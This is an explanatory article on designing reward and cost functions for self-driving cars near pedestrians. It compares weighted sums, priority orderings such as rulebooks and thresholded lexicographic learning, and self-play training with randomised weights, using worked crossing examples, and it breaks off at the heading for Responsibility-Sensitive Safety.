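# Reward specification for self-driving cars around pedestrians in ordinary traffic

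## What a reward function is and what happens at a crossing

Reward specification means expressing what a machine should achieve as numbers that a computer can add up and compare. For a self-driving car, those numbers have to cover the safety of people outside it, its progress along the route and the comfort of its passengers. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each step of driving, and engineers train or program the car to make the total as large as possible. A *cost function* is the same rule with the sign reversed, so that lower is better. Pedestrians make reward specification harder than other traffic does because they have no protection in a collision and can change direction within a single stride.

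One ordinary encounter shows most of the difficulties. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a marked crossing without traffic lights, and a person standing at the kerb may or may not step out. When the car is 30 m away, it will reach the crossing in three seconds at its present speed. Its path covers the strip of road between 1 m and 3 m from the kerb, and the person will walk at 1.4 m/s if they step out.

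### From sensors to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, planning produces a path and speed for the car, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. At the crossing, perception might detect an adult standing still 30 m ahead, half a metre from the road edge. Prediction might estimate a one-in-five chance that the person will step out within three seconds. The planner would then compare options such as holding speed, slowing down or stopping.

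A system of this kind applies its objective at the planning stage. The planner computes a cost for each candidate course and chooses the one with the lowest cost, so that cost has to include whatever the designers think about injury, lost time and jolted passengers.

According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, much of the industry was moving by 2024 and 2025 to *end-to-end* systems, in which one jointly trained network turns sensor input into driving commands. Developers commonly train such a network in two phases. The network first learns to imitate human drivers, and it picks up the way those drivers weighed safety against delay without developers having to specify it. The network then improves through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that takes place largely in simulation. Developers need a reward for this second phase, and Nebot and Berrio Perez say it encodes goals such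 as wider safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions.

Researchers also use objectives to grade finished models. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), covers the main benchmarks. nuPlan combines indicators of safety, progress, staying on the drivable surface, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. WOD-E2E measures how closely a planned path agrees with the paths that human raters preferred in rare scenes. A grade can also become a training target, and Guan and colleagues warn that training on rewards may overfit a model to the thresholds in the metric. Deciding what the objective should include is much the same problem at all three points where one is used.

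### Reward, return and policy

Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, simulated one driver and one pedestrian at a real zebra crossing in Leeds. They wanted to reproduce human behaviour, not to control a real car. They kept the reward as simple as they could, so it is a convenient example. The simulated driver receives a reward of 40 − 0.5*t* for getting past the crossing, where *t* is the elapsed time. It loses 40 for a collision, and 30 for coming within 5 m of the crossing without yielding while a pedestrian is at or near the kerb there.

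Each of those numbers is a reward, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole drive. In the example encounter, with *t* in seconds, a car that holds its speed is past the crossing after about 4 s. It gets 38, less 30 for failing to yield, for a return of 8. A car that stops, waits about 3 s for the person to cross and pulls away again needs about 12 s and gets 34. A car that drives on and hits the person gets −70. Stopping has the highest return only because of the penalty for not yielding. Without that penalty, driving past while the person is still on the kerb would return 38, compared with 34 for waiting. The penalty also applies when the person at the kerb doesn't intend to cross.

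A *policy* is the rule by which the car chooses an action in each situation, for example "brake at 2 m/s² whenever someone stands within a metre of the road". One drive is not enough to judge a policy, because the person steps out on some drives and stays put on others. Reinforcement learning therefore seeks the policy with the highest expected return. In the notation of Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*,

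*J*(π) = E[*G*(τ)],

where π is the policy, τ is a drive that the policy produces, *G* is the return of that drive and E is the average over all the drives that might occur.

Most reinforcement-learning systems also use a *discount factor*, a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every time step until it arrives. With a factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the 38 for driving past shrinks to about 25 and the 34 for waiting shrinks to about 10. Before any penalty for not yielding, driving past is now ahead by about 15 instead of 4, so the discount factor acts as a second, less visible penalty for delay. Knox and colleagues regard discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm and leave it out when working out which drives a reward function rates higher.

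The reward for arrival comes only at the end, and a learner that starts by acting at random may take a long time to find it. Designers may therefore add rewards along the way, such as a small one for each metre covered. This is called *reward shaping*, which means giving extra reward for behaviour thought to help learning, as distinct from reward for the outcomes wanted. Wang and colleagues do something similar with their simulated pedestrian, who earns reward for each bit of forward movement and so does not wander sideways. However, the learner can end up collecting the extra rewards at the expense of the outcome. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but Knox and colleagues, who found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they examined, rarely saw designers separate shaping rewards from rewards for outcomes.

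### Measuring safety, progress and comfort

The crudest measure of safety is whether a collision happens. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed penalty is the same for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. One remedy in their review is a penalty of *x*(*v*² + 0.5), where *v* is the car's speed at impact and *x* is a constant. The penalty is then 100.5*x* for an impact at 10 m/s and 4.5*x* for one at 2 m/s. But a penalty for collisions alone gives the same score to a car that narrowly misses someone and a car that gives them plenty of room.

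This is why some rewards use measures of near-collision. The most common is *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. If the person steps out when the car is 15 m away, the car arrives 1.5 s later. By then the person has walked 2.1 m and is in the middle of the car's path, so the time to collision when they step out is 1.5 s. Rewards that use this measure typically apply a penalty only when it falls below some threshold, and may increase the penalty as the time shrinks. The assumption of constant speed and direction is a weakness. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at signalised intersections, notes that turning, braking and changes of path by pedestrians often violate it.

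Time to collision has a more basic problem at the kerb. A person standing still is not on a collision course, so there is no time to collision to calculate, as *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) reports of its own track trials. In the example, the measure has no value until the person moves, and then it is suddenly 1.5 s. A reward based on it alone gives the car no reason to slow down for someone who might step out.

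*Post-encroachment time* is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there. If the person sets off when the car is 30 m away, they clear its path after about 2.1 s and the car arrives at 3 s. The gap of 0.9 s avoids a collision but is uncomfortably close. The value can be observed only after the encounter is over, so *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) concludes that it can inform later control decisions but cannot be used to warn of the same event.

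A simpler alternative is distance, usually combined with speed. Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, give a car near a pedestrian the reward

−ζ *v*²/(*d* + ε),

with a further fixed penalty on contact. Here *d* is the distance to the person, ζ sets the weight and ε is a constant added to the denominator. The fraction has a physical reading, since *v*²/*d* is twice the steady deceleration that would stop the car within the distance *d*. The penalty therefore rises with how hard the car would have to brake. Whether it measures an outcome or merely shapes behaviour is open to argument: nobody is hurt when a car passes close and fast, but the person on the kerb may well be frightened.

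Abouelazm and colleagues found several cruder measures of progress: rewards for reaching the destination, distance covered and speed, and penalties for each passing second or for straying from a target speed. Asodia and colleagues multiply speed by a weight, so a car earns no progress reward while it waits at the crossing. Speed is easy to measure at every step, but a car can collect reward for it while driving away from its destination. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer to reward distance along the planned route.

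Comfort depends mostly on deceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) reports that well-rated braking in earlier studies peaked between 0.5 and 1.3 m/s². In its own trial, 36 people rode in an automated car on an empty test track and rated all three braking patterns positively, including one that peaked at 1.5 m/s². All the braking was planned, for curves, a speed-limit sign or a stop sign, and nobody was in the road. It is less clear whether deceleration or jerk matters more. Horn and colleagues cite work in which jerk affected comfort more than acceleration did, while *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* reports reasonable agreement from models that emphasize acceleration. Quite a few of the rewards in the review by Abouelazm and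 colleagues leave out comfort.

Asodia and colleagues add together three terms for safety, speed and smoothness. When a risk score computed from the camera image passes 0.75, the safety term turns on and the speed term turns off. The smoothness term, which penalizes the square of the change in speed, always applies. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) starts from the same kind of terms for emergency braking near pedestrians, so this form of reward is still in use.

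### Why the three objectives conflict

The distance a car needs to stop is

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is its speed, *t* the time before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. The first part is the road covered before braking starts, and the second is the braking itself, which grows with the square of speed. At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and hard braking at 7 m/s², the car covers 5 m and then 7.1 m, or about 12 m in all.

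Passengers would find that stop violent. At 1.3 m/s², the upper end of the range in the earlier comfort studies, the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 43 m. The car in the example is 30 m away, so it can no longer make a stop that passengers would rate well, and stopping at the crossing now requires braking at 2 m/s². If it brakes at once and the person was only waiting for a friend, it has lost several seconds and annoyed whoever is behind. Holding its speed for another second gives it more information about what the person intends, but it will then have to brake harder if it needs to stop. Once it is within 12 m, it can no longer stop before the crossing.

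A reward with terms for collisions and progress but none for comfort favours deciding as late as possible. Roughly this happens in simulators that don't limit braking and jerk. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, describe learned policies that avoid collisions with sharp, last-second braking and steering well outside the range of even aggressive human drivers. Penalising harsh movement is the obvious fix, but they observe that comfort then competes with progress through an adjustable weight, and comfort violations become rarer without disappearing. Too heavy a penalty is also dangerous, because it discourages hard braking when a pedestrian needs it.

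### Four views and four questions

Researchers hold four main views on how to combine the three objectives. Some would give each objective a weight and add the results into a single score, which is the usual practice in reinforcement learning for driving according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Others would rank safety first, so that progress and comfort count only when choosing among actions that are already safe enough. A third group objects that both schemes treat the pedestrian as an obstacle, and wants the objective to include how the pedestrian responds to the car and the pedestrian's own interests in the outcome. A fourth group doubts that anyone can write down the right numbers, and would have the car learn its objective from how people drive or from which drives they prefer.

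The four views part on questions that the car at the crossing cannot avoid:

- How large a chance of hitting the person is acceptable in exchange for getting anywhere at all?
- Must the car give way to everyone at the kerb, even if in a busy street it then hardly moves?
- How sure must it be that the person will step out before it brakes?
- If a parked van hides the kerb, how fast may the car drive past it?

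## The case for one weighted score

Adding up the objectives, each multiplied by a weight, gives a *weighted sum*. With traffic rules alongside safety, progress and comfort, the reward at each step of driving is

*r* = *w*₁ × safety + *w*₂ × progress + *w*₃ × comfort + *w*₄ × traffic rules.

The designers choose the weights, which work as exchange rates. If a collision scores −1,000 and each second of delay scores −1, one collision counts the same as 1,000 seconds of delay.

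The main argument for weighing injuries against seconds of delay, which many people dislike, is that a car makes this trade whatever its designers say. As Abouelazm and colleagues point out, risk goes up as soon as a vehicle leaves a standstill, so a car whose reward gave no weight to progress would gain nothing by setting off. Passing someone at the kerb at 10 m/s instead of 5 m/s saves a few seconds but slightly raises the chance of hitting them. Fixed rules make the same trade. If a rule makes the car yield whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, and yielding takes 10 seconds, the car behaves as if a collision were as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay, even if nobody who wrote the rule compared the two. Designers can only choose whether to write the exchange rate down, and writing it down lets other people check it and object.

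A single exchange rate between delay and collision risk also keeps the car consistent. Suppose the car accepts a 10 s delay at one crossing to remove a 0.1% chance of a collision, but drives on at the next crossing when a 2 s delay would have removed the same 0.1%. If it had driven on at the first crossing and accepted the delay at the second, the total risk would have been the same and the trip 8 s shorter. This argument assumes that only total risk and total delay matter, but the person who bears the extra risk at one crossing gains nothing from the car's caution at the other.

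### The terms in the sum

Abouelazm and colleagues broke published driving rewards into terms and grouped the terms by objective. The table lists the common terms and the main weakness they found in each group. "Headway" is the gap to the vehicle in front.

| Objective | Terms in use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Penalty for a collision, either fixed or scaled by speed, damage or who was hit; penalty for a short time to collision, distance or headway | A fixed penalty ignores severity, and damage is very hard to calculate outside a simulator |
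| Progress | Reward for arrival, distance, speed, acceleration or overtaking; penalty for elapsed time or for standing still | A long wait can cost more than a crash |
| Comfort | Penalty for strong acceleration, jerk, sharp steering or hard braking | A penalty for hard braking can conflict with safety |
| Traffic rules | Reward for staying in lane; penalty for speeding or following too closely | No way to handle several rules at once or a justified exception |

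For safety, Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a penalty for collisions, graded by severity and by who was hit, with a continuous term for risky driving.

Their sharpest criticism concerns rewards for progress. They use an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the car's path. If the car is penalised for each second it waits, the penalties eventually add up to more than the penalty for a crash, and driving into the obstacle scores better than waiting. The car would face the same incentive if a long line of schoolchildren were on a crossing. Target speeds cause a milder version of the problem. Designers often set the target at the speed limit regardless of traffic or weather, so a car loses reward when it slows down for someone at the kerb.

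Traffic rules get the least thorough treatment. Most of these terms concern lanes, speed and headway. Abouelazm and colleagues cite only one reward that covers right of way, the rule that matters most at a crossing.

Abouelazm and colleagues also object to the way designers combine the terms. Most of the rewards they reviewed add the terms without weights, which encodes no priority among them. A weighted sum largely avoids this objection. Their other two objections are more serious. Designers who set weights by hand have no intuitive guide to the right balance, and the best weights may differ from one context or manoeuvre to another. Designers can partly address this variation by building the context into a term while keeping the weights fixed, for instance with a target speed that drops near a school. Abouelazm and colleagues acknowledge that the main alternative, a priority ordering, can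 also need hand-tuned thresholds.

### A pedestrian braking reward from 2017

An early reward written specifically for pedestrians shows how much someone can learn from published weights. Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to decide when to brake for a person at the roadside. At each step of 0.1 s the car received

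*r* = −(α*d*² + β) × Δ*v* − (η*v*² + λ) × *B*,

where *d* is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, Δ*v* is the speed lost during the step, *v* is the car's speed, and *B* is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. The weights were α = 0.001, β = 0.1, η = 0.01 and λ = 100.

The first part of the formula discourages early braking. With distance in metres and time in seconds, losing 1 m/s of speed lowers the reward by 0.5 when the pedestrian is 20 m away but only by about 0.13 at 5 m. The second part is the collision penalty, which grows with the square of the speed.

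In training, the car started at 10 to 60 km/h with a pedestrian five seconds ahead. The pedestrian walked out in half of the episodes and stayed put in the rest. The car could hold its speed or brake at one of three strengths, up to 9.8 m/s², and coming within 3 m of a crossing pedestrian counted as a collision. As the car improved, collisions became too rare for it to learn from reliably, so Chae and colleagues stored them in a separate "trauma memory" and mixed ten of them into every training batch.

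Chae and colleagues then ran 10,000 trials at each of a range of times to collision, measured when the pedestrian set off. The car hit nobody when it had 1.5 s or more. The collision rate was 0.74% at 1.3 s and 61% at 0.9 s, and they attribute those collisions to the car going too fast to stop in time even with full braking. The car never stopped for a pedestrian who stayed put. But the simulated pedestrians only crossed or stood still, while real ones also hesitate and turn back.

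The weights have effects that the collision rates don't show. Chae and colleagues made the collision penalty depend on speed so that the car would still slow down when it could not avoid an impact. Yet speed hardly affects the penalty, which is 100.04 at 2 m/s, 101 at 10 m/s and 102.8 at 60 km/h. Once an impact is certain, slowing from 10 to 9 m/s lowers the collision penalty by about 0.2, but the penalty for braking is larger than that unless the pedestrian is within about 10 m. Below 5 m/s, braking before a certain impact never raises the total reward.

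The reward also favours late, hard stops. Stopping from 10 m/s with 5 m to spare incurs a penalty of about 2.4 with the weakest braking and about 1.5 with the strongest, because stronger braking can start later and the formula has no term for comfort. Anyone with the four weights can work this out on paper, which supports the claim that a weighted sum can be inspected, although someone still has to do the calculation.

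*Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (2020) kept the earlier design's speed-squared collision penalty, added a penalty for stopping too early, and gave the car a constant reward for every step that incurred neither penalty. Unless all episodes last equally long, a car can collect more of this constant reward by driving slowly.

### The yield-or-go choice

The trade is easiest to see when the car has only two options. Suppose yielding costs 6 units of delay and prevents any collision, while driving on costs nothing unless the car hits the pedestrian, which costs 1,000 units. If *p* is the probability of a collision, driving on has an expected cost of 1,000*p*. The car goes whenever

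1,000*p* < 6, or *p* < 0.6%.

In general the threshold is the cost of yielding divided by the cost of a collision:

| Cost of yielding | Collision penalty | The car goes if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 6% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |

Only the ratio of the collision penalty to the delay penalty matters, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change how the car drives. A large collision penalty gives pedestrians little protection if the delay penalty is large too.

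The probability *p* combines the chance that the person at the kerb steps out with the chance that the car hits them if they do. If the first chance is one in five, a threshold of 0.6% means the car drives on only when the second is below 3%. A car that drove on 1,000 times with *p* just under 0.6% would hit about six people. Few designers would accept that many collisions, and the advantage of the weighted sum is that it lets them see the number.

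Other terms also change the threshold. If the reward subtracts another 2 units for the discomfort of braking, the total penalty for yielding is 8, and the car will proceed at a collision probability of up to 0.8%. A seemingly harmless term for passenger comfort therefore lets the car take more risk with pedestrians' safety.

The same calculation works for published rewards. In *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the learning car loses 0.01 at every time step and 10 for a collision. It would therefore accept up to 0.1 percentage points of added collision risk for each time step it saves by not yielding, or 2% to avoid a 20-step delay. Designers often choose these numbers by trial and error without calculating the implied risk, which can be surprisingly high.

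### Settings outside the weights

The trade-off depends on the discount factor as well as the weights. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step of 0.1 s, a collision 8 s ahead is 80 steps away, so its penalty of 1,000 units is multiplied by 0.99⁸⁰ and becomes about 450. If the 6-unit penalty for yielding applies immediately, the car's threshold for yielding rises from 0.6% to about 1.3%. For a collision 3 s ahead, the penalty is discounted to 74% of its full value and the threshold is about 0.8%.

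The threshold shifts only because the penalty for yielding comes earlier than the penalty for a collision. If both came at the same time, discounting would shrink them by the same factor and the threshold would stay at 0.6%. Discounting therefore mainly weakens the case for early precautions, such as easing off the accelerator 80 m before a crossing.

The effect of discounting also depends on the length of a time step. The same factor of 0.99 applied every 0.3 s leaves 76% of the penalty at 8 s. Anyone comparing two rewards needs to know the discount factor and the step length as well as the weights.

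A reward term called "time penalty" may not reflect how much reward a car loses by waiting. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, list every reward term they used to train a simulated driver. In the setting they chose for final use, the time penalty is 0.000025 per second and applies only while the car is moving or accelerating, so a car that stands at a crossing for ten seconds incurs no penalty for that time. But the wait delays the bonus of 1 for reaching the goal by about 33 steps, which lowers the bonus's value by about 0.03 at their discount factor of 0.999. The car also misses out on 0.025 in reward for moving along its lane.

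Whether a collision ends the simulated drive is another such setting. If it does, the car loses all the reward it could still have earned, on top of the stated penalty. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) ends a drive after a collision with another vehicle only if the driver's collision weight is at least 0.5. A driver with a weight of 0.50 can therefore lose far more in a crash than one with a weight of 0.49.

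So a weighted sum is open to inspection only if its designers publish these settings along with the weights.

### Training over many weightings at once

A policy trained on one set of weights is at best optimal for those weights. If the designers later decide the car should be more cautious, they have to change a weight and train again. Recent work avoids this by training a single policy on many weightings.

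The method builds on *self-play*, in which copies of a policy control the road users in a simulator and improve by interacting. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a system called Gigaflow to train a driving policy this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. In later systems based on Gigaflow, each simulated driver starts an episode with randomly drawn reward weights and receives them as input alongside its observations. The policy learns to drive under each setting of the weights, so its operators can later change its driving style by changing that input.

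Gigaflow trained one policy for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but all three used the same vehicle-like motion model. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gave each type of road user its own motion model, reward and kind of goal, and trained all three together. The main weights are below. Where a range is given, each road user draws a random value from it for each episode.

| Term | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
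|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 2.0–4.0 | 0.5–2.0 | 1.0–3.0 |
| Extra collision penalty per m/s | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplier if the other party is a pedestrian | 2 | none | none |
| Leaving the permitted area | 2.0–4.0 | none | 0.5–2.0 |
| Harsh movement | 0–0.1 | none | none |
| Moving along the lane | 0–1.0 | none | 0.25–0.75 |
| Being on the road outside a crosswalk | none | 0.5–2.0 | none |
| Exceeding a personal speed limit | none | 0.5–2.0 | 0.25–1.0 |
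| Reaching a goal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The collision and goal terms apply once, when the event happens, and the other terms build up over time. A car that hits a pedestrian at 10 m/s loses between 6 and 10, which is six to ten times what it gains from reaching a goal. A pedestrian who spends two seconds on the road away from a crosswalk loses between 1 and 4, which is at least as much as reaching the goal is worth.

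The comfort term counts how many measures of acceleration and jerk exceed a limit. For a car, the acceleration limit is 3 m/s², so it can brake more than twice as hard as passengers rated well in earlier studies without a penalty, provided that the braking builds up smoothly. Chang and colleagues took the limits from the upper end of recorded human driving, which reflects what drivers sometimes do rather than what passengers like.

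The policy was trained on 32 graphics processors in a simulator described in *TerraZero* (2026), starting from random behaviour and using no recordings of human drivers. The simulator placed pedestrians on crosswalks and along road edges and kept giving them new goals. Each road user had access to its own reward weights but not to anyone else's, so a car could not tell in advance whether a pedestrian was cautious or bold. The training also hid some road users' goals to make the policy rely more on the surrounding scene.

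The gains in realism were modest for pedestrians. Chang and colleagues tested the policy on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark that compares simulated movement with recorded traffic. Simulated pedestrians scored 0.724 out of 1, compared with 0.711 when every type of road user had the car's reward and 0.708 when they also shared one way of moving. Across all road users, the policy scored 0.721, compared with 0.752 for a leading model trained on human recordings.

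The effect on the cars was larger. Chang and colleagues used the policy to drive a car through InterPlan, a set of difficult simulated scenes that includes jaywalkers and construction zones. The policy scored 67.5 on the official 80 scenes, compared with 54.2 for a version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On the full set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 70.1 and 66.7. Cars apparently learn more from people who react to them than from scripted ones, but the two versions also differed in whether they trained with cyclists. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the random weights. Chang and colleagues have not tested the policy on real roads, and they warn that conventions such as right of way may not emerge when the reward leaves them out.

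### Choosing a style to deploy

Randomised weights produce different kinds of driver. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, obtained aggressive, normal and cautious traffic from one network by changing only the ten weights they fed it. Sisask and colleagues checked how closely behaviour followed the weights. They found that drivers with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of the collisions between vehicles. Drivers with a low weight for staying on the road left it more often, but raising that weight above 0.25 made no difference.

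Giving a policy adjustable reward weights as inputs may somewhat reduce its performance. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a policy that received three reward weights scored 94.7% at reaching its goals, compared with 99.3% for the same basic system without them. That result comes from a reimplementation of the Gigaflow approach, so other versions may not show the same drop.

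Someone still has to decide which driving style to put on the road. Rowe and colleagues trained across random weights, then fixed a single "careful-driver" setting for final use. This setting has the highest collision weight in the training range and no weight on exceeding the speed limit, although the simulator caps speed separately. The training doesn't show whether this setting is right for a street with a school on it. Random weights let designers compare several styles on the same network and choose one after training instead of before, but designers still need a reason from outside the training to prefer one style to another.

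Adjusting the weights also cannot make up for a term missing from the sum. Sisask and colleagues tested their policy at simulated crosswalks with all the main weights at their maximum, but the reward had no term for how to treat pedestrians. The car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for driving past someone who is waiting to cross. They also found that some cars avoided the penalty for running a red light by swerving into the oncoming lane, which the simulated stop line did not reach.

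Researchers who train with weighted sums don't always evaluate with them. In Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark, a car scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The weights for comfort and lane position count only if the car passes all three tests, so smooth driving can't make up for hitting someone.

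## The case for ranking safety above everything else

Distelzweig and colleagues used their all-or-nothing tests only to grade finished driving systems. Other researchers want the same principle in the objective the car optimizes, because in a weighted sum enough saved time can always outweigh a danger to someone's life. If a collision counts the same as 1,000 seconds of delay, the car would choose a guaranteed collision to save 1,001 seconds. A larger penalty only raises that threshold. The trade is also unfair, since the passengers gain the time while the pedestrian bears the risk without having agreed to it.

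The alternative is a *priority ordering*, in which a lower objective counts only when choosing among actions that satisfy every higher one. This is also called a lexicographic ordering, because words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when they share the first. Engineers can get much the same effect with a constraint that rules out unsafe actions before the car compares the rest on progress and comfort.

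### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues present the most general scheme of this kind in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They developed it for the cars of their company, nuTonomy. In their scheme, an outcome is the complete movements of everyone in the scene, and a *rule* assigns each outcome a number for how badly it violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities between them. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

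A car sometimes has to break a rule, so the size of the violation matters. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Under this measure, a car that can no longer avoid a collision still has a reason to brake, because halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter.

The priorities may be incomplete. Suppose the rulebook for the crossing puts harm at the top and delay at the bottom. Between them are two rules, one for keeping 1.5 m clear of people and one for staying in lane, with no priority between the two. The person at the kerb, 1 m from the car's path, stays where they are:

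| Outcome | Harm | Shortfall in clearance | Crosses the centre line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past in lane | 0 | 0.5 m | No | 0 s |
| Drive past over the centre line | 0 | 0 m | Yes | 0 s |
| Stop and wait | 0 | 0 m | No | 8 s |

Stopping ranks above driving past in lane because it leaves more clearance, which matters more than delay, its only disadvantage. The same reasoning puts stopping ahead of crossing the centre line. Stopping would still rank first if the wait were eight minutes, and nobody could reverse that by adjusting a weight.

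If the car is too close to stop, the rulebook does not determine which of the other two outcomes to choose. Designers can settle this by ranking one rule above the other. Censi and colleagues tried ranking clearance and lane keeping in both orders when planning a path around a stationary vehicle. The path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher and stayed in the lane when lane keeping ranked higher.

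NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They treat only the top priority, human safety, as beyond discussion. They think regulators should hold a public debate before setting the other safety and liability priorities, while cars could learn details such as the clearance threshold from local driving. Designers may also combine rules into a weighted sum, but only if the rules have equal rank.

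A rulebook ranks outcomes, but a car has to choose an action before it knows the outcome. The table assigns zero harm to driving past only because the person stays at the kerb. Censi and colleagues exclude planning from their paper, so they don't settle how the top rule should treat a small chance of harm.

### Learning with a tolerance

In *Navigation in Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2021) applied a priority ordering to a simulated car among pedestrians. They used thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, a method whose original form dates from 1998. A *Q-value* is the discounted return that the car can expect after taking a given action. Most systems learn one set of Q-values for a single combined reward, but Deshpande and colleagues trained two networks, one for safety and one for speed, each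 with its own reward.

The car could speed up at 1 m/s², hold its speed, slow down at 1 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s². At each step it chose as follows:

1. The safety network gives each of the four actions a Q-value.
2. The car keeps the safest action and any other whose value is at least τ times as high.
3. The speed network picks its favourite from the actions that remain.

Suppose τ is 0.9 and the safety values are 10 for braking, 9.5 for slowing down, 9.2 for holding speed and 6 for speeding up. The cutoff is 9, so the car rules out speeding up and lets the speed network choose among the other three. A τ of 1 would leave only actions tied for safest. Deshpande and colleagues don't give the τ they used.

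A percentage tolerance also stops working when values are negative. If the safest action has a value of −1, the cutoff is −0.9. No action reaches it, so the car can take only the safest one. If the safety reward consists only of penalties, values are never positive, so the tolerance would disappear whenever the car expected any danger.

The safety reward is −4 for a collision, with a further term when a pedestrian is crossing within a distance *d*ᵣ of the car:

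*d*ᵣ = max(*v*²/(2*a*), *d*₀),

where *v* is the car's speed, *a* its maximum deceleration and *d*₀ a fixed minimum. This is the braking distance, which is 6.4 m at 8 m/s with braking at 5 m/s². The near-collision term, as printed in the author version of the paper, is

exp((*d* − *d*ᵣ)/*d*ᵣ),

where *d* is the distance to the pedestrian. Deshpande and colleagues call this a penalty, but it is positive, rising from 0.37 at contact to 1 at the edge of the range. Adding a minus sign would not repair it, because the penalty would then shrink as the car got closer.

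The speed reward has a simpler fault. Up to the target speed, the printed formula is (target − speed)/target, which gives a car more reward for driving slower. With the paper's target of 8 m/s, a car gets 0.875 at 1 m/s and 0 at 8 m/s. The sign is almost certainly a mistake. With it reversed, the reward rises from −1 near standstill to 0 at the target, which fits the separate −1 that the paper gives a stationary car. The trained cars also averaged between 5.5 and 6 m/s, which is hard to explain if they got the most reward for driving very slowly.

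Deshpande and colleagues tested the cars in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with up to 30 pedestrians within 35 m of the car. The pedestrians walked at 0.4 to 1.2 m/s, and 80% could cross the road. For comparison, two other cars learned from the sum of the safety and speed rewards. The table covers 100 drives per car in the training environment. Where the table gives two figures, the second is for a version of the network with a memory of recent steps.

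| Measure | Summed reward | Ranked objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Drives without a collision | 97% and 98% | 100% and 100% |
| Average speed (m/s) | 3.5 and 5.1 | 5.6 and 6.0 |
| Stops per drive | 11.5 and 7.0 | 6.1 and 6.1 |
| Average distance to the closest person crossing ahead (m) | 0.46 and 0.61 | 0.69 and 0.82 |

In unfamiliar towns, the ranked cars again had no collisions, while the others completed 96% and 98% of drives without a collision. The ranked cars were also faster. Deshpande and colleagues say the other cars made extra stops because they were constantly balancing the penalty for near-collisions against the reward for speed.

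The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranking beat an unweighted summed reward, which doesn't show that it would beat a well-tuned one. A run of 100 drives without a collision is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The streets had no other vehicles, and an average gap of 0.8 m from someone crossing is uncomfortably small.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

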